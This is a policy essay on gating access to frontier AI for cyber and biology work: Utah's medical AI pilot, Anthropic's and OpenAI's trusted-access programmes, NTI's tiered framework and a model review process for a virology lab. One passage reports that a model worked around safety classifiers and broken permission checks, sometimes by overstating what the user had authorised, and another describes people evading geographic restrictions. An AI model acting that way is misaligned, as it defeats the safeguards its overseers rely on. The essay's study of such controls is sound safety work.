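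The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months and covers only the services in Nolla's proposal. All the parties must sign any change to that proposal. Nolla may not sell patients' data, and its terms of service may not disclaim liability for physical harm that the AI's output causes. The liability condition gives the company a reason to keep checking the AI after the state stops paying close attention. The state should also treat a new model as a change to the proposal, because a clean record from the first 500 patients is little evidence of how a different model will perform.

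Nolla had been prescribing for only two months by early December, and no results appear to be public. The clearest criticism is of the Doctronic pilot. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the state's agreement with Doctronic, and regulators replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The board's members have the clinical expertise that such a decision needs, so it is worrying that most of them objected to an agreement the state had already made. Nolla's pilot goes further than Doctronic's, since choosing a first treatment takes more judgement than renewing one.

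### Comparing the three

| | EU AI Act | US federal agencies | Utah and Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Listed types of use, public and private | Agencies' own uses, without research or national security systems | One product for one condition |
| Who reviews | Usually the supplier, with national authorities able to intervene | Someone in the same agency, with outside audits later | Two state agencies approve the plan; the company runs the monitoring |
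| Information so far | None on the high-risk duties | Thousands of short public entries, many incomplete | Reports to the state; no public results |

Utah's review most closely resembles a biology committee's. A named applicant submits a written plan, officials approve it before work begins, and the conditions limit what the applicant can do. The review is more independent than the federal ones, although the AI office has a duty to encourage innovation as well as to protect the public. But it would be hard to scale, because officials negotiated a separate contract for a handful of creams and could not do that for every AI product in a hospital, let alone a state.

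The federal agencies have shown that an organisation can list thousands of uses and apply some safeguards to hundreds of them. Their ratings are the weak point, and checking them would take little work. An outside reviewer could spend ten hours on each of the 110 uses that agencies first presumed high-impact and then decided were not, and finish in 1,100 hours, less than one person's working year. Two more people could check a random sample of 300 of the roughly 3,000 uses that nobody flagged, which would give the first decent estimate of how many risky uses the agencies' own reviewers miss.

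## Can model-level gating and use-specific review be combined?

Federal officials rate their own uses of AI, and virologists classify their own experiments, so someone who wrongly says that no review is needed can usually carry on. Testing the model can make restriction the default instead. If testers find that a model could help someone make a weapon, the developer blocks the relevant requests for everyone, and a laboratory that needs them answered has to apply for access.

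The hospital's triage tool needs separate treatment because it endangers patients by doing its job badly, and a test for dangerous abilities won't detect that. A combined design would keep a list of consequential uses for such cases, as the AI Act does. Only where the danger is misuse would it use the model's tested abilities to decide which uses need review.

### Trusted access for cybersecurity

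Developers already run part of this design, called trusted access. In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing by giving about 50 organisations a restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, to look for flaws in important software. *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that by the June expansion, the partners had found more than 10,000 high or critical flaws, or about 200 for each original partner. The flaws still need fixing, but the model was clearly useful despite the restricted access.

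*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work because attackers and defenders use the same skills to find flaws. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, described in Anthropic's applicant guide, *Cyber Verification Program*.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
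|---|---|---|---|
| Work it permits | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks, writing attack tools | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

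Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their registration details. A company's own red team (staff who attack its systems to test them) must also show evidence of a security programme and of its members' skills. It must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The US government helps review every application for the top level.

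Approval relaxes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a bank's red team still can't ask about dangerous biological viruses. Extortion and mass destruction of data remain forbidden at every level. Anthropic normally keeps records of what approved users do so its staff can examine sessions that software has flagged. A security firm needs separate approval for each service it offers to clients.

These checks happen outside the model so that a user can't skip the application and unlock the model just by claiming to be a penetration tester. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does.

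OpenAI launched a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* describes new levels of identity verification and a variant called GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to be more permissive. OpenAI gave that variant to American and British government testers to evaluate its abilities and safeguards. This testing matters more here than at Anthropic, because a retrained model may behave differently from the one that passed the original tests.

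Some business customers have contracts under which the provider keeps no record of their requests. VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* reports that such customers may face extra restrictions even after approval. This seems a fair trade, since OpenAI can't check those customers' requests.

### Narrower access for biology

When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards in August 2026, it acknowledged that the model was still not usable for professional biology research and promised to address this through trusted access. The trade publication R&D World reported that by the time Fable 5.1 came out, Anthropic had begun admitting selected American organisations to a Life Sciences Verification Program that it developed with the US government. Admission is by invitation only, so most laboratories cannot apply.

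OpenAI accepts applications only from organisations. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets the terms for its ordinary models, and a separate process covers GPT-Rosalind, the company's most capable system for biology. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced in May that vetted developers and US government partners working on biodefence would also get access to GPT-Rosalind.

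The terms resemble a dual-use policy. The applicant describes its research and may use the model only for the activities in its approved application. It attests that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by its staff, and a named person who oversees access. It must report suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. The permitted categories range from vaccine development to "laboratory research support", so how much an approval limits the applicant depends on how precisely it described its work.

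Neither Anthropic's guide nor OpenAI's terms gives the number of applications refused or of approved users who later broke the rules. The known failures involve people who evaded the controls. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons development. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, researchers evaded geographic restrictions and hid the purpose of their work. Anthropic blocked them without knowing whether they wanted a weapon. These cases show that monitoring can catch people whom the first checks miss, but they don't show how many people monitoring misses. Gounder also points out that no law required Anthropic to act.

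### The Nuclear Threat Initiative's proposal

Specialised biological AI tools, which are trained on genetic or other biological data, raise the same problem in a different form. Academic groups build many of them and often publish everything. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a report for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), proposes four risk levels and two kinds of access: downloading the whole model or using it through an API.

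| Risk level and example | Who may download the model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1: predicts whether proteins interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2: a general model of many organisms' genes, without laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3: designs gene-therapy viruses that evade immunity | The same, with a reason for access | Identifiable, legitimate users |
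| 4: trained on dangerous pathogens and validated with new experiments | The same, with a specific project | The same, with a reason for access |

Keeping the model behind an API relaxes the requirements by one step because the developer can watch for unusual requests and maintain the safeguards. API access can also help honest users who lack powerful computers. For a level 2 download, checking the user's email address and institutional affiliation might be enough. At level 4, the developer would look at grant documents or contact a second person who knows about the project.

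When an order matches a pathogen, suppliers of synthetic DNA often ask for more than that, including a biosafety officer's signature. Carter and Butchello argue that the lighter checks are justified because software supplies no physical material. The July 2026 policy on risky biology makes the same distinction.

The framework's weakest part is the choice of level. Developers would assess their own tools, and Carter and Butchello acknowledge that no best practices exist for this. They suggest looking for three warning signs: new experimental data, designs unlike anything in nature, and the ability to work across many organisms.

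A tool's level can also change after release. Lena Park reports in Forkast that researchers from Stanford and the Arc Institute showed in August 2026 that their Evo 1 and Evo 2 models could design fully functional viral genomes. Under the framework, such laboratory validation is one reason to assign a higher level. But the developers had already published Evo 2's weights, so nobody could withdraw it.

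Jaime Yassif of NTI says the organisation will next define the risk levels more clearly and help develop a platform to demonstrate managed access. CEPI, a foundation that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, plans similar tiers for the data and tools on its own platform.

### The virology laboratory, step by step

Suppose a university laboratory with 12 staff wants a new frontier model to help it compare how natural H5N1 strains infect human airway tissue and work out why some of its cultures fail.

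An outside evaluator first tests the model against cutoffs it has already published. Suppose the model scores just above the cutoff on a virology task, as Mythos 5.1 did. A model just below the cutoff would be hardly safer, so doubtful cases should count as dangerous. Like the P3CO reviewers, the evaluator has to judge a danger before it occurs, but a fixed cutoff is clearer than the P3CO standard of "reasonably anticipated". Testing an ability also covers viruses that nobody has put on a list.

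The developer then restricts advanced virology for every customer. Dual-use policies also required oversight of certain kinds of experiment, but they applied to federally funded research and relied on scientists to report their own work. The default restriction applies regardless of who funds the work or whether the virologist thinks it is risky. It also blocks some harmless questions. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, Anthropic kept a safety margin even when it loosened its biology safeguards in August.

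To get an exemption from the restriction, the laboratory submits something like a research protocol. The protocol names the staff, viruses, tasks and connected equipment. The laboratory attaches the approvals of the university's biosafety and dual-use committees so that the reviewers don't have to repeat the committees' work. The written plan makes an open-ended purpose more definite. The laboratory also lists the other models it uses, because two models can be dangerous together even if neither is dangerous alone. The university signs the application, so an institution that could lose grants is answerable for the 12 users.

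A body independent of both the model's seller and the virologist's employer decides the case. P3CO review sat above the funding agency to provide the same independence, and the single review body planned under the 2026 policy could perhaps do this work. The body should apply P3CO's fourth principle by asking whether a less risky method, in this case the weaker model, would be good enough. Anthropic already asks applicants for Specialized Access to explain what they can't do at the access level below.

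Suppose the body approves the strain comparison and the help with failed cultures, but forbids any help with choosing mutations that make the pathogen spread more easily. It publishes its reasons without the sensitive details, so that other laboratories can learn from the decision. HHS, by contrast, never explained how its reviewers applied their principles.

The developer turns that decision into software settings. Only the 12 named accounts get access, and only from university devices. The software allows the approved virology questions but still blocks connections to laboratory equipment and requests about increasing transmissibility. The idea of a risk-reduction plan comes from biology, and the software addresses a failure in the EcoHealth case, where the limit on viral growth depended on researchers reporting their own results.

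This step is technically the hardest. Anthropic's cyber programme lifts safeguards by level, not by project, and a classifier may not reliably distinguish a question about infecting airway cells from one about spreading between them. Controls outside the model can also fail. Anthropic's monitoring caught rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

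Logging replaces the yearly progress report, which in the EcoHealth case arrived almost two years late. The provider records every request and answer as it happens, and software checks the records for signs that the work has moved from comparing strains to enhancing them. The laboratory may reasonably worry about exposing its unpublished ideas, especially if the developer sells its own products for scientists. The review body should therefore control who reads the records, and the developer's commercial staff should never see them.

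The body also audits some sessions at random, a practice adapted from the 2026 biology policy. It should sample ordinary customers' biology sessions too, with identities removed, because otherwise nobody will know what the classifiers miss, just as nobody knows what biology's committees missed. The body could also test its own vetting by submitting applications from invented laboratories.

When the developer replaces the model, it repeats the original tests and checks that the laboratory's blocks still work. The approval carries over if nothing important has changed, but the laboratory must apply again if the new model is much better at virology. Biology's yearly checks on approved projects would be too slow for models that change every month or two. Anthropic's cyber programme is less strict than this design because each level automatically includes new models, so an approval granted for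 Opus 5.5 could cover a successor with abilities that no reviewer considered.

The workload looks manageable. If 1,000 laboratories applied each year and each case took 40 hours, the body would need 25 full-time reviewers. It would need another 15 to spend two hours rechecking each case after each of 12 model changes a year. Adding 30 people to test the models brings the total to about 70. This excludes audits, and the number of laboratories is only a guess.

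### How the three regimes compare

The combined column assumes that a law gives the review body its powers, and that hospitals and other users on the separate list still go through their own review.

| Test | Gating only | Use review only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cases caught | Misuse of hosted models, if the safeguards hold; few triage errors | Faults at deployers who apply; few attackers | Both kinds, with the same weaknesses in the safeguards |
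| Harmless cases blocked | Whole fields, such as virology | Many ordinary uses wait for approval | Mainly specialists who wait, are refused or can't apply |
| Cost | About 30 testers for 120 models a year | 6,250 reviewers for a million deployments at ten hours each | About 70 people for testing and laboratories, plus the listed uses |
| Speed | One decision per model | Days to months per use; changes can require new review | Immediate for most uses; days to months for applicants |
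| Accountability | The developer | The deployer and its reviewers | Separate duties for all three, with some risk of blame-shifting |
| Harms that escape | Stolen secrets, copied weights, mistakes by deployers | Stolen secrets, attackers who never apply, flaws shared by many deployments | Stolen secrets, copied weights, shared flaws |

The combined regime does best on harmless cases, as long as reviewers answer promptly. A laboratory whose application goes unread for a year is no better off than under a ban, as the biology projects suspended since 2025 show.

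### Who gets left out, and who decides?

Checks on legitimacy favour well-known institutions. Carter and Butchello's interviewees raised this concern, particularly about researchers in the Global South, and several asked for flexible criteria. A new university may have no famous scientists, and an independent biologist can't use OpenAI's programme at all. Small firms have an easier time in cybersecurity. A testing firm without a recognised accreditation can still qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers, publishes information about its services and can show recent work.

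Biology programmes could offer a similar route, and a larger university's committee could vouch for a small laboratory. Carter and Butchello also want funders to help with computing costs. These are good remedies for excessive paperwork, but an invitation-only programme would first have to let uninvited laboratories submit their evidence.

The programmes also give developers a great deal of power over science. OpenAI can suspend a laboratory at its sole discretion, without a refund, and Anthropic can withdraw cyber access on similar terms if it sees activity that violates its policies. Park suggests that Anthropic is using its safety architecture to gain an advantage over competitors. Even if Anthropic's motives are good, a drug firm that competes with one of Anthropic's partners might doubt that it would get a fair hearing.

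An independent body with published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal would mostly answer this objection. However, a government can misuse the same power. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers the administration had approved. OpenAI went along with this but said such a process should not become the long-term default. A body that merely passes on the White House's choices would be independent of the developer but not fair to applicants.

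Foreign researchers are in an even weaker position. Mythos 5 was off limits to all foreign nationals for two weeks in June, and Anthropic's first life-science participants were American organisations. Ron Fouchier's H5N1 group in the Netherlands would have had no obvious way to get access. Nationality need not be a permanent barrier. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had received access. Countries could recognise one another's reviewers, although dishonest applicants would then look for the most lenient reviewer.

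### False identities and approved insiders

A fraudster can forge an affiliation or steal an approved user's password. Anthropic asks Red Team applicants for evidence it can check in a public registry, and usually doesn't accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot. From 15 December 2026, even its lowest level will require phishing-resistant login methods and no longer allow long-lived access keys. These measures should stop casual fraud, but a hostile state is harder to stop because it can register a real company, wait a year and hire certified staff.

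Random audits and a gradual start would limit the damage. As in Utah's pilot, reviewers could examine every session at first and only a sample later. But an applicant can be genuine and still dangerous. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, who would presumably have passed any check of identity, employer or expertise. Reviewers might spot such a person's plans in the logs, unless the questions looked like the laboratory's normal work.

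### When an open model can do the same

Restrictions achieve little once anyone can download an equally capable model, because attackers switch to that model while honest laboratories still have to do the paperwork. The review body should therefore compare what each restriction blocks with what the best open models can do, and lift the restriction when it no longer makes much difference.

Until then, a restriction gives defenders time, and its value depends on how they use that time. In cybersecurity they can do a lot, as the 10,000 flaws found through Project Glasswing suggest, because a company can sometimes fix a flaw within days. Vaccines and treatments take much longer to develop. Still, the American rules on buying synthetic DNA don't take full effect until October 2027, and keeping a dangerous ability out of general use until then would make the DNA checkpoint more useful.

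Controls on training data could extend the delay, though they cannot restrict data that is already public. Carter and Butchello note that a developer who trains on unpublished data can manage access to the model partly by managing access to the data. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) discusses their proposal alongside one in *Science* on governing biological data.

### Problems the combined design leaves unsolved

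Testers can restrict only the abilities they think to test. If a model has a dangerous skill that nobody anticipated, it stays open to everyone by default, and no laboratory has to apply to use it. Even for known dangers, someone has to choose the cutoff, and there is almost no evidence connecting test scores with the chance of a real attack.

An attacker can also divide a project between providers, asking one about growing a virus and another about storing it, so that neither sees enough to become suspicious. Providers could share warnings, but they would then be exchanging information about customers, most of whom are innocent.

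The design doesn't cover what developers do with their own models before customers get them, which is when the worst break-ins of 2026 happened. The independent body could review internal testing too, but the developer would still control the computers, records and much of the expertise the reviewers need.
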